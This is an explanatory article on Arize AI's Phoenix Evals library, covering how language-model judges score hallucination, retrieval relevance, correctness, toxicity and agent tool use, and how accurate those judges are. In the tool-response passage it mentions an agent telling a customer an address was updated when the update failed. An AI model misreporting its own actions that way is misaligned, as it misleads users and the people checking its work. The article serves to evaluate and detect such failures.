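# Arize AI's Phoenix Evals: using language models to judge hallucination and answer quality

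## What is Phoenix Evals, and how does one of its judges reach a verdict?

Phoenix Evals is an open-source software library from Arize AI, a San Francisco company, for checking the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The library sends that output to a second language model with written grading instructions and collects the grades. Developers use it to check chatbots, document-search assistants and software agents, whose wrong answers often read as smoothly as correct ones.

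Arize has two products. Phoenix is open source, and teams can run it on their own machines. Arize AX is the commercial platform, which *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) describes as a managed service for tracking AI applications in production. The evaluation library dates from 2023, according to Arize's guide *LLM-as-a-Judge* (last updated September 2026). Dynatrace (2026), a Boston company that sells software-monitoring tools, announced on 13 August 2026 that it would buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash. The sale had gone through by 2 October, according to *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026).

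LLM-as-a-judge means using a language model to grade an output against written criteria. The usual alternatives are human graders, who are slow and expensive, and ordinary code, which can check whether two strings match but not whether a paragraph contradicts a refund policy.

Much of the library concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to the user's question and asks a model to answer from them. These documents are the reference text. In Phoenix Evals, a hallucination is an answer containing a claim that the reference text does not support, even if the claim is true, whereas in everyday talk about AI the word covers any falsehood a model makes up.

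### One judgment, step by step

In an example from Arize's guide, a customer asks about the refund policy. The application retrieves a sentence stating that customers can request a refund within 30 days of purchase, but the model answers that the customer has 60 days. The judge receives a one-line prompt to answer YES or NO on whether the response reflects the retrieved text, and it returns NO because the policy gives 30 days. The library's own judges work the same way, but with a longer prompt and fixed labels.

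The code first fills in the judge template, a fixed prompt that states the criteria and has slots for the data. Arize prints the original hallucination template in full in the documentation for its TypeScript package. The template describes the task, then defines a hallucination as an answer that is not based on the reference text or that "assumes information that is not available in the reference text". It then has slots for the query, the reference text and the answer, and ends with the question of whether the answer is factual or hallucinated. In the refund case, the code fills the slots with the customer's question, the 30-day sentence and the 60-day answer. Few applications store their data under the template's names, so the developer supplies a mapping between the application's names and the template's. If the application retrieved several documents, the mapping joins them into one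 string.

The code then sends the filled prompt to a judge model the developer chooses. Arize lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the supported providers. The template alone turns a general-purpose model into a hallucination judge, and switching models while keeping the same template in effect changes the judge.

Next, the library has to get one of a short list of permitted labels, known as the rails, from the model. Version 1 used a template instructing the model to reply with a single word, then searched the reply for one of the rails. A reply such as "...Incorrect!" became "incorrect", according to an answer on Arize's community forum. Version 2 passes the permitted labels along with the prompt and requires a model capable of tool calling or structured output, features that make a model fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. The developer can also attach a description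 to each label, but Arize's *Evals*, the library's technical reference, advises against it because models do not reliably follow that format.

Sometimes a judge produces no usable label, a result that version 1 marked NOT_PARSABLE. One common cause was a mismatch between template and rails, such as a template that asked for "right" or "wrong" when the rails were "correct" and "incorrect". Arize's *How do I resolve Phoenix Evals showing NOT PARSABLE?* lists two more: a reply that ran past the model's length limit, and incomplete JSON (the structured format in which the reply arrives). When a developer runs version 2 over a table of answers, it retries a failed call up to ten times by default. If the call still fails, the row gets no score and the code records the error in a separate column. By default, the run also stops there. Developers can switch that off, but then they should count the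 blanks before averaging, because if long answers fail more often than short ones, the average gives short answers too much weight.

The current judge for this task is called Faithfulness. Arize's *Faithfulness* lists its two labels as "faithful", which scores 1.0, and "unfaithful", which scores 0.0. A working judge labels the refund answer "unfaithful", and the library records 0.0. The score does not measure how confident the judge was or how bad the error is, so an answer with one unsupported date gets the same 0.0 as one that is entirely invented. The average score over many answers is the share that the judge called faithful.

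The library can also prompt the judge to explain its verdict. This was optional in version 1 and is on by default in version 2. In the refund case, a useful explanation would cite the 30 days in the policy, so a developer could quickly check whether the judge used the right sentence.

### Why the judge cannot check the world

The faithfulness judge receives three pieces of text and a question about how they relate. It does not search or have access to the company's real policy. If the retrieved page is out of date and the company now allows 60 days, the chatbot's answer is true, but the judge should still mark it unfaithful. If the chatbot had repeated the old figure of 30 days, its answer would have been false but scored 1.0.

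This is by design. Arize states that the faithfulness judge is not meant to validate general knowledge, and an earlier Arize page gave Michael Jordan's birthday as an example of a question the hallucination judge was not useful for. A high faithfulness score therefore indicates that the answering model used its documents faithfully, but the judge does not check the documents themselves, so someone else has to keep them accurate.

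### Scoring the judge itself

A judge can be wrong too, so developers test it on answers that people have already labelled, often by measuring precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low.

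If 20 of 100 answers are hallucinated and a judge flags 16 answers, 12 of them correctly, its precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. The judge is right on 88 of the 100 answers, which sounds much better but doesn't show that it missed eight hallucinations.

### Relevance, correctness and toxicity

The relevance judge evaluates the retrieval stage of a RAG application, which comes before the answer. It takes the user's request and the retrieved text, and classifies whether the text is relevant to the request. In the refund example, the retrieved sentence is relevant, so the error came from the model that wrote the answer. If the application had retrieved a page about delivery times instead, the error would have come from the search.

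Arize has changed both how much text its relevance judge labels at once and what counts as relevant. The version 1 template, in Arize's *Retrieval (RAG) Relevance*, has the model check one document at a time for an answer to the specific question. The current judge, described in Arize's *Retrieval Relevance*, gives a single label to everything a search returned, joined together. The label is "relevant" if any meaningful part helps with the request, even when the rest is off the subject. A document with half of the answer would pass the newer test but fail a literal reading of the older one, so a team's relevance scores may rise when it switches judges, even if its search hasn't changed.

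The Correctness judge has the name most likely to mislead. It receives only the question and the answer, with no reference text, and decides whether the answer is accurate, complete and consistent. It must therefore rely on facts the judge model learned in training. Arize's *Correctness* recommends it for general knowledge and as a "quick gut-check" for this reason. It is close to useless for the refund question, because training would not tell a model what one shop's policy is this month.

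According to Arize's *Q&A on Retrieved Data*, the older judge of answers did have a reference. It received the retrieved text along with the question and answer, and used that text to decide whether the answer was correct. This test also differs from faithfulness. If a customer asks how long they have to request a refund and the chatbot replies that customers can request refunds, the reply is faithful to the policy but doesn't answer the question.

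The toxicity judge needs the least input, a single piece of text that may be the model's answer or the user's message. Arize's *Toxicity* counts text as toxic if it is hateful or discriminatory, demeans or insults someone, directs abusive language at a person, or threatens or incites harm. Criticism of an idea or a piece of work does not count. An older Arize template included "inappropriate language" without requiring a target. It also told the judge not to let toxic text through as non-toxic, which pushes doubtful cases towards a flag. For example, a user's message swearing at a broken printer could well be toxic under the old wording but not under the new.

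### From document labels to retrieval scores

A search system returns its results in order, best first. If the judge labels each result, a developer can use the labels to check how good the ordering was, which isn't possible with one label for the whole batch. Arize's *Retrieval Evals on Document Chunks* describes this setup, in which the judge runs on every retrieved passage in turn.

Suppose a search returns four documents and the judge labels them, from the top, relevant, irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant. Precision at 4 is the share of the four that are relevant, which is 2/4 = 0.5. It ignores order, so it would still be 0.5 if the two relevant documents came last. This is the search's precision, which is separate from the judge's own precision.

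Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes order into account. Each relevant document adds 1 divided by log₂(rank + 1) to a total, so a document further down the list adds less. NDCG is this total divided by the highest total possible for any ordering of the same documents.

| Rank | Credit if relevant | Actual order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/log₂2 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
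| 2 | 1/log₂3 = 0.631 | 0 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1/log₂4 = 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/log₂5 = 0.431 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.500 | 1.631 |

NDCG is 1.500/1.631, or about 0.92. If the pattern changes to irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant, relevant, precision at 4 stays at 0.5, but NDCG falls to (0.631 + 0.431)/1.631, or about 0.65.

A single wrong verdict can change the score a lot. If the judge mislabels the top document as irrelevant, only the document at rank 3 adds to the total, the best possible total becomes 1, and NDCG drops from 0.92 to 0.50. The judge also receives only the documents the search returned, so a search that misses the best document in the collection can still score 1.0.

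### What version 2 changed

Arize released version 2.0.0 of the library on 17 September 2025. This version replaced the main version 1 functions, which Arize's *Phoenix Evals Migration Guide* tells developers to stop using. Version 2 initially kept a hallucination judge, with the labels "factual" and "hallucinated". Arize has since deprecated that judge in favour of Faithfulness, which takes the same three inputs.

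The change made scoring consistent between the Python and TypeScript packages. A hallucinated answer had scored 1 in Python but 0 in TypeScript, so an average of 0.1 meant that one answer in ten was hallucinated in Python and nine in ten in TypeScript. Under faithfulness, a supported answer scores 1 in both packages.

Arize later reused the old name for the judge described in *Hallucination*, which checks a response against the whole conversation, including the results of any tools the model called, and labels it "hallucinated" or "grounded". User messages, tool results and retrieved documents count as evidence. The assistant's own earlier statements don't count, so one fabricated claim can't support a later one. The response can also use ordinary general knowledge that doesn't contradict the evidence. Anyone comparing hallucination scores over time needs to know which of the two judges produced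 them.

The other large addition concerns agents, which are models that act by calling software tools such as a flight-booking system. Tool Selection judges whether the agent picked the right tool. Tool Invocation judges whether the call includes the required fields, whether the agent invented any fields, whether the values match what the user asked for, and whether the call contains private data. Tool Response Handling, which Arize's *Changelog* dates to February 2026, judges what the agent did with the result. An agent should fail this last check if it tells a customer their address has been updated when the update failed.

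Phoenix, like AX, has a built-in toxicity judge, although Arize's pages are inconsistent about this. Arize's *SDK Eval Metrics*, the current Phoenix catalogue, includes the judge, and the judge's documentation page gives the code for loading it from the library. But the September 2026 guide lists it for AX and not for Phoenix, and the table of built-in judges for version 3.1.0 of the library, from May 2026, omits it. Arize seems to have added the present version after May. The documentation page still lists its benchmark results as "Coming soon".

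The table gives the position in the current documentation.

| Judge in Phoenix | What it receives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Question, answer, reference text | Current |
| Hallucination (conversation) | Conversation record, latest response | Current |
| Hallucination (original) | Question, answer, reference text | Deprecated; use Faithfulness |
| Retrieval Relevance | Request, all retrieved text together | Current |
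| Document Relevance | Question, one document | In the technical reference, missing from the catalogue |
| RAG Relevance (version 1) | Question, one document | Legacy, due for removal |
| Correctness | Question, answer | Current |
| Q&A on Retrieved Data | Question, answer, reference text | Legacy, due for removal |
| Toxicity | One text | Current |
| Tool Selection, Tool Invocation, Tool Response Handling | The agent's conversation and its tool activity | Current |

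The catalogue also has judges for conciseness, refusals and signs of user frustration. Most of these judges run from code, and only Correctness, Tool Selection and Tool Invocation come ready-made in Phoenix's browser interface, according to Arize's *Pre-Built Metrics*. The older names are still in use. AX offers templates called Hallucination, Q&A and RAG Relevancy, and *Arize Phoenix*, a guide to running the judges from MLflow, another open-source AI platform, describes a Hallucination judge that returns "factual" or "hallucinated", as the original did.

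## How accurately do the judges detect hallucinations?

Arize's first published benchmark, which was printed with a template from October 2023, tested seven models as judges, all now several generations old. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72, meaning that 93% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations, but it missed 28% of the hallucinations. Claude 2 caught more hallucinations but also wrongly flagged more answers, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.95. Google's PaLM 2 had perfect precision but caught only 44% of the hallucinations.

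Arize did not publish the dataset's name, the number of examples or the share that were hallucinated. Without the number of examples, readers can't tell whether small differences, such as an F1 of 0.84 for one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4, are due to chance. The examples may have come from HaluEval, a 2023 collection of about 35,000 examples that Phoenix benchmarking code uses for this template. Its question-answering part pairs each question with a right answer and a hallucinated one. If a test uses both kinds of answer equally often, half of its answers are hallucinated, a far higher share than in most applications.

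### What happens when hallucinations are rare

Suppose half of Arize's test answers were hallucinated. Out of 1,000 answers, GPT-4 would catch 72% of the 500 hallucinations, or 360. If those 360 make up 93% of the answers it flags, it would flag about 387 in total. The other 27 would be false alarms, or 5.4% of the 500 sound answers.

Now suppose only 9% of answers are hallucinated, roughly the share Arize later found when models were trying to answer properly. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 are hallucinated, and GPT-4 catches about 65 of them. It also wrongly flags 5.4% of the 910 sound answers, or about 49. Its precision is therefore 65/114, or 0.57, which means more than four in ten of its flags are wrong even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

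A judge's precision is rh / (rh + f(1 − h)), where h is the share of answers that are hallucinated, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate on sound answers. The table applies this formula to three of Arize's judges.

| Judge | Implied false-alarm rate | Precision, half hallucinated | Precision, 9% hallucinated | F1, half hallucinated | F1, 9% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
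| GPT-4 | 5.4% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude 2 | 23.8% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

Claude 2 had the highest F1 of the seven models in Arize's test, but it ranks last of these three when hallucinations are rare. A team that relied on the published F1 could have chosen a judge whose hallucination flags were mostly wrong.

These figures depend on a guess that half the test examples were hallucinations. If only 20% were, the same precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, and GPT-4's precision when 9% of examples are hallucinations would be 0.84 instead of 0.57. Without the test's class balance, we can't predict from Arize's table how a judge would perform in live use.

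### LibreEval, a larger test

In 2025 Arize released *LibreEval*, a much bigger dataset, and documented its methods. It contains 74,917 examples in seven languages, about 71% of them in English. Each example has a question, a passage of reference text, an answer and a label of "factual" or "hallucinated".

Arize collected the passages between November 2024 and January 2025 from sites such as MedlinePlus, Investopedia and the documentation for the MongoDB database. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B then wrote questions about the passages. A little over half of the questions were ordinary. Arize designed the rest to be difficult, for instance by asking about future events or containing errors.

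The same three models wrote the answers. Some prompts asked for a sincere answer based on the passage, so any hallucination would occur naturally. Others asked for a particular kind of falsehood, such as a wrong name or a subtle exaggeration. Arize calls every answer to the second kind of prompt synthetic, even if the model did not hallucinate as instructed.

| English answers | Labelled factual | Labelled hallucinated | Total |
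|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere prompt | 20,181 | 1,984 | 22,165 |
| Prompt to hallucinate | 15,079 | 15,600 | 30,679 |

The 9% in the earlier example comes from the first row of the table. It is probably higher than the rate in an ordinary application, because so many of the questions were trick questions. The table also shows that 89% of the hallucinated English answers are synthetic, so a judge's overall recall on this dataset mostly reflects how well it catches synthetic errors.

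Arize labelled the answers by running three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the Phoenix hallucination template and taking the majority vote. (In a later recap, Arize names Llama 3.2 as the third judge instead of Qwen.) People also labelled 15,024 of the examples, but after two audits of 100 examples each, Arize decided not to use the human labels in determining the final label.

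### Who was right, the judges or the people?

Annotators at the data-labelling company Labelbox provided the human labels. They saw the judges' verdict and explanation before answering in the first audit, but not in the second, which used 100 new examples. In both audits, the LibreEval researchers reviewed the labels by hand and decided which were correct.

| | Annotators saw the verdict | Annotators did not see it |
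|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed with judges | 96% | 81% |
| Judges correct | 94% | 92% |
| Annotators correct | 93% | 85% |

Agreement fell from 96% to 81%, too large a drop for the choice of examples to explain. Annotators who saw a verdict probably tended to agree with it, so only the blind audit is a fair comparison.

On that audit, Arize concluded that the judges were the better labellers. The evidence for this is thin. When two sides disagree and there are only two labels, one side must be right, so the published percentages imply that the authors sided with the judges in 13 of the 19 disagreements and with the annotators in 6. Tossing a coin 19 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The judges may well be better than these annotators, but 100 examples can't establish it. Arize also does not state whether the authors knew whose label was whose when they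 decided. (The first audit's figures cannot all be exact counts, since four disagreements can't produce a difference of one.)

Even if the judges are right 92% of the time, their votes are an unreliable standard for natural hallucinations, because an 8% error rate is nearly as large as the 9% of sincere answers that they labelled hallucinated. Arize also found that people and judges disagreed more than four times as often on sincere answers as on synthetic ones, so the errors are likely to be concentrated in the sincere answers, where hallucinations are rarest.

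Arize then used the votes as the correct answers when it scored individual models, which favours the models that voted. GPT-4o, for example, is marked wrong only when both other judges vote against it, whereas a model outside the panel has no vote. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written many of the questions and answers. They scored highest among the untuned models, and Arize acknowledges that helping to write the data may have given them an advantage.

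Labelling and testing also used the same Phoenix template. If its wording led most models to overlook a certain kind of error, the panel would label answers with that error factual. The model under test would do the same, which would raise its score.

### Natural hallucinations are harder to catch

The most useful result in LibreEval is that untuned models missed a larger share of natural hallucinations than synthetic ones. Arize reports that average recall was "22.20%" lower on natural hallucinations, but does not specify whether this means percentage points. If a judge catches 80% of synthetic hallucinations, it would catch about 58% of natural ones if the figure is in points, or 62% if it is a proportion.

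Arize's web summary of the project, *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, puts the drop at about 35%. The two figures would be consistent if the first is in percentage points and the second is a relative decrease. In that case, the average model would have caught about 63% of synthetic hallucinations and 41% of natural ones. Arize has not confirmed this reconstruction.

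The web summary also lists the opposite as a key finding, that synthetic hallucinations are far harder to detect. This looks like a misreading of how often the judges flagged each group. They flagged synthetic answers more often, which is expected because the model that wrote those answers had been told to make things up.

The direction of the gap is believable, but its size is uncertain because the sample of natural hallucinations may be small. Arize lists 3,444 LibreEval examples in its evaluation, and if they had the same mix as the English data, only about 130 were natural hallucinations. A drop of about this size would still matter. If 9% of answers were hallucinations, and GPT-4's recall fell from the 0.72 in the 2023 benchmark to 0.50 with the same false-alarm rate, it would miss half the hallucinations and more than half of its flags would be false.

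Some of the gap may come from an unclear definition of hallucination. Natural hallucinations in LibreEval were mostly incomplete answers and wrong relationships between facts, such as a mistaken cause or quantity. Performance also dropped most on incomplete answers, for both tuned and untuned judges. But an incomplete answer may contain nothing unsupported, and then it isn't a hallucination under the Phoenix template. If a refund policy covers unopened goods for 30 days and a chatbot mentions only the 30 days, the answer could badly mislead a customer, yet it is hard to say which words are unsupported.

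The judges seem to have had the same difficulty. When Arize told models to leave out critical details, the panel labelled about 91% of the resulting answers factual. When it did label a synthetic answer hallucinated and incomplete, its three members were unanimous only 36% of the time. A team that cares about omissions should write a separate test for them.

### Training a small judge

Arize also used LibreEval to train cheaper judges. The smallest is Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that a company can run on its own hardware. Arize says tuning it costs about $30 and running it costs roughly a tenth as much as running GPT-4.

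LibreEval's test set is a poor measure of how well the tuning worked. Arize removed duplicates only when the question, passage and answer all matched, so the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers. Some test questions were also close paraphrases of training questions. A tuned model could therefore score well by memorizing the training questions. Arize acknowledges this problem and used HaluEval for its main result instead.

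Before tuning, the Qwen model's F1 on HaluEval was 38% behind that of an untuned GPT-4o-mini. After tuning on English data it was 7% behind, and a version tuned on several languages was 8% behind. This is a large improvement for such a small model, and it was measured against labels that did not come from LibreEval's panel. However, the tuned model's precision fell by 13–16% while its other scores rose by about 30%.

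That trade-off looks better on HaluEval than it would in live use. Arize tested correct and hallucinated answers in equal proportion, but false alarms reduce precision much more when most answers are correct. The gain also did not carry over to all four of the other datasets. On one, built from conversations about Wikipedia topics, the untuned Qwen model did better than the tuned ones.

HaluEval is a somewhat odd choice, since Arize had built LibreEval partly because it thought GPT-4 had probably seen HaluEval in training, which would inflate GPT-4's scores. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 may have seen it too, so the remaining 7% gap could be too large or too small.

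### An outside comparison

*AI Hallucination Detection Tools* (Ermut, June 2026) reports a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple of three tools that use a language model as judge: Phoenix's original hallucination judge, Weights & Biases (W&B) Weave and Comet Opik. Each tool judged the same 100 answers, which consisted of a correct answer and an invented one for each of 50 questions. In one case, the source gave a hotel group's headquarters as Delhi and the invented answer was Mumbai.

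| Tool | Hallucinations caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W&B Weave | 43 | 2 | 91% | 4 s |
| Phoenix | 42 | 2 | 90% | 2 s |
| Comet Opik | 22 | 0 | 72% | 8.5 s |

Weave beat Phoenix by only one answer. Opik's result is clearly different, but Ermut does not name the model behind each tool. In Arize's 2023 figures, changing the model while keeping the same template moved recall from 0.44 to 0.95, so Opik's difference from the other two may have little to do with the tools. Ermut suggests that Opik uses a stricter threshold and that Phoenix reports its confidence. The second claim is wrong, because the Phoenix score is only the label converted to a number.

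The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With two false alarms out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If 9% of answers contain hallucinations and Phoenix's recall is 84%, precision could be anywhere from below 0.4 to above 0.9. Measuring a 4% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points takes about 370 sound answers.

Ermut does not name the source of the questions or state whether AIMultiple has commercial ties to the three vendors. The test is still useful as a check from outside Arize because it shows Phoenix doing well on short answers with one swapped fact. Such errors are easier to detect than an error in a qualifying clause of a mostly correct answer.

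Good tests of hallucination detectors are scarce in general. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, lists the properties that a benchmark for these detectors should have and finds that no existing benchmark has all of them. Arize cautions that a judge that does well on one dataset may miss failures in another application.

### Judges that return a probability

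The newest alternative to a Phoenix judge is Jev, a "decision model" that doesn't write text. The company TypeSafe released it on 15 September 2026. Bennett (2026) explains in *Decision model benchmark* that the developer supplies the permitted answers along with the question, and the model estimates how probable each answer is. According to Karo (2026) in *What Is Jev?*, TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens (word pieces) and nothing for output. A million hallucination checks of 1,000 tokens each would therefore cost $42.

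On 23 September, Arize published a comparison of Jev with two large language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on accuracy, cost and speed. It also covered how hallucination detection changes with the threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as hallucinated.

A threshold lets developers adjust how readily answers are flagged, which a Phoenix label doesn't. If Jev gives an answer a 0.35 probability of being hallucinated, the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave it at 0.5 without checking whether that suits their task. The best threshold also depends on how common hallucinations are. One chosen on a test set that is half hallucinations may flag far too many answers when the real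 share of hallucinations is 9%.

TypeSafe's launch evidence did not settle how accurate Jev is. Four days after the release, *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that TypeSafe's tests measured Jev's agreement with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not whether its verdicts were right. LibreEval's labels have the same weakness. TypeSafe had also not published a calibration curve, which would show whether about 80% of the answers given an 80% probability of being hallucinated actually are.

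Better evidence came from outside both companies. Li, Miao and Padman (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared Jev with 16 other judges and used blinded human reviewers to help decide which verdicts were correct. On checking facts against supplied evidence, which is close to what the faithfulness judge does, Jev came within three percentage points of the strongest language model in the study, for 0.36% of the fee. It fell further behind when it had to check a derivation or avoid being swayed by a long wrong answer.

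On several of the benchmarks, most of that gap was in cases where Jev's confidence was low. Padman and colleagues tried accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to the stronger model. This combination kept 99% of the stronger model's accuracy and cost less.

In a follow-up for Arize in October, Bennett compared eight decision models. The hallucination test used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers from several language models, so it avoids the deliberately produced errors that make up most of those in LibreEval. The leading models were close in accuracy, but most of them changed their verdicts when the question was worded badly, so a threshold tuned for one wording may not suit another.

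Arize now offers Jev in AX as an experimental judge. It returns labels and confidence scores but no written explanation, according to Arize's *Jev-as-a-judge*. When it flags the refund answer, a developer has to work out that the sentence about 30 days is the problem.

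## How far can a model be trusted as a judge?

Jev outputs a probability. An ordinary language model will also return a number if the template asks for one, but Arize has advised against this since March 2024.

### Numbers or labels

The advice comes from an experiment in *Why You Should Not Use Numeric Evals for LLM As a Judge* (2024), by Arize's co-founder Aparna Dhinakaran and Evan Jolley. They took a correctly spelled passage, misspelled a known share of its words and asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral (an open model from Mistral AI) to score how much of the text was misspelled, from 0 to 10. A text with 30% of its words misspelled should score 3, and one with 80% should score 8. They ran each test several times and took the median. In two more tests, they added sad or frustrated wording and asked the models what share of the sentences contained it.

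GPT-4 gave a score of 10 to every text with at least 10% of its words misspelled, sad wording in more than 30% of its sentences, or frustrated wording in more than about 70% of its sentences. Its median score was right only for untouched texts. Claude did slightly better on spelling but varied widely between runs, sometimes scoring a text with 80% of its words misspelled between 1 and 4. Mixtral, the smallest of the three, came closest to the correct scores.

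GPT-4 gave a 10 to every text in which at least one word in ten was misspelled, so its scores couldn't separate a careless text from an unreadable one. In effect, they showed only whether a text had spelling mistakes. A team that checked only for repeatability would still have approved GPT-4 as a judge, because its scores varied little between runs.

This is weaker evidence for labels than the title suggests, because Dhinakaran and Jolley did not test labels on the same texts. They also asked the model for a proportion, which requires counting, and language models are bad at counting. Scoring helpfulness is a different task, and they acknowledge that other researchers had reported good results from numeric scores, for example in grading translations.

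Arize made the missing comparison in September 2025, when Dhinakaran and Sri Chavali compared scores with yes-or-no labels and letter grades on newer models, including GPT-5-nano. According to a summary on the website Plushcap, which gives no figures, scores had become somewhat more consistent since 2024 but still clustered in broad bands or stuck at one value. Labels and letter grades were more stable and matched human annotations better, though they lost some finer distinctions. Arize says two outside practitioners, Hamel Husain and Eugene Yan, reviewed the work.

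Letter grades also form an ordered scale, so the gain may come from having fewer steps rather than from avoiding numbers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports this, finding that models and people agreed most closely on a scale of 0 to 5. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which can be lower when a judge always scores two points too high, whereas the more familiar Pearson correlation would still be perfect.

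Arize's *Evaluator Best Practices* recommends even shorter scales, preferring 1–3 to 1–5. The judge handles each answer in a separate call, so it can't compare an answer with earlier ones that scored a 3. Arize suggests building a finer score from several yes-or-no questions and points out that five of them have 32 possible combinations of answers. If each question counts equally, though, there are only six possible totals. BinEval, a method described in NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, also splits each criterion into yes-or-no questions, so a developer can see which question lowered the score.

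When Langfuse, a competing tool, added true-or-false scores, *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores* (Pakzad, 2026) still recommended numeric scores for continuous qualities such as helpfulness. Arize also accepts numeric scores for comparing versions of a prompt. A pass rate can hide progress, since it stays the same if a new prompt only makes passing answers clearer.

Another option is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends this for subjective qualities such as tone, because studies found such comparisons more stable and closer to human annotations than direct scores. It describes direct verdicts as more suitable for judging faithfulness to a source. Developers should run each pair in both orders, since an answer's position can affect the verdict.

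### Does asking for reasons help?

Arize's August 2025 research review, *Evidence-Based Prompting Strategies for LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguishes asking a judge to explain its verdict from chain-of-thought prompting. Phoenix asks for an explanation by default. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the judge step-by-step instructions for reaching a verdict.

The review cites studies in which asking a judge for an explanation made its repeated verdicts more consistent and closer to human ones. Explanations also help with debugging. If a judge keeps marking answers down for being long, its explanations may reveal this when the labels alone would not.

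The order of the label and explanation could matter, because a model writes its output one token at a time and can base the label on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. An explanation written afterward may just justify the label. In the one controlled comparison Arize cites, order made little difference to accuracy. Arize still recommends putting the explanation first as a sensible default.

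The evidence for step-by-step instructions is mixed. They improved factual accuracy in one study of medical questions. Arize thinks they may also help when a judge must check several claims against a source or compare an agent's tool call with the list of available tools. On simpler or more qualitative tasks, they made no difference or reduced agreement with people. Arize suspects some of the reported gains came from clearer prompts and advises against adding stock phrases such as "think step by step".

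Reasoning models already work through a problem before answering, so step-by-step instructions mostly add cost. According to Arize, these models use roughly three to twenty times as many tokens as their ordinary versions. If cost rose in proportion to tokens, monitoring that costs $100 a day with an ordinary model would cost $300 to $2,000 with a reasoning model. Arize therefore recommends using reasoning models only for judgments that need several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge.

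In August 2025 Arize recommended asking every type of judge model to explain its verdicts. It now cautions that explanations do not always help and tells developers to test how they affect accuracy, speed and cost. Explanations waste money if they don't improve the verdicts and nobody reads them.

Results from one judge may not carry over to another. Ragas, the maker of another evaluation library, tested several prompt changes meant to improve judges. Its *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that none consistently helped every model, and that large reasoning models benefited most, gaining up to 10 points in F1.

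### Do models favour their own answers?

A team can save effort by using the same model to run its application and grade it, but that model may give higher grades to text that resembles its own. Arize's *Should I Use the Same LLM for My Eval as My Agent?* describes an October 2025 test for this bias. Arize built a film-recommendation agent with three tools that selected recent films by genre, sorted and reviewed them, and wrote short previews. Four models each ran the agent on the same 50 questions, then each graded all four sets of answers as good, partial or bad. Arize converted these grades to scores.

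| Judge | Score for own agent | Average for other three | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 55.6% | +9.4 | 7.4 to 11.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.3% | 78.0% | +4.3 | 3.6 to 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 66.4% | +6.1 | 2.9 to 9.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.6% | 65.9% | +4.7 | 2.9 to 7.0 |

All four models scored their own agent above the average of the others. As Arize acknowledges, this could be bias, but an agent could also have earned its higher score. To separate the two, Arize collected human scores and subtracted them from the judges' scores.

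| Judge | Own agent, judge minus human | Other three, judge minus human | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −6.0 | −6.3 | +0.3 | −1.9 to 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.3 | +16.7 | −7.4 | −8.3 to −6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +31.5 | −5.6 | +37.1 | 35.9 to 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.4 | +4.3 | −5.7 | −8.2 to −2.9 |

Arize concludes that only Gemini inflated its own scores. But the tables imply that people gave Gemini's agent 41%, compared with 71% for GPT-4.1's, 73% for Claude's and 72% for Qwen's. This difference accounts for most of the result.

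If Gemini had given all four agents the same score, Arize's method would still have subtracted 41 from the score for Gemini's own agent and an average of 72 from the others, producing a gap of +31. Only the remaining 6.1 points of Gemini's actual gap come from Gemini scoring its own agent higher. The other three judges have Gemini's weak agent in their comparison group, so equal scores would give them gaps of between −9 and −12. Their small or negative gaps therefore don't show that they were neutral or hard on themselves.

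A lenient judge over-scores any weak agent, whichever model runs it. Claude's scores for the other three agents, one of which ran on Gemini, were 16.7 points too high on average.

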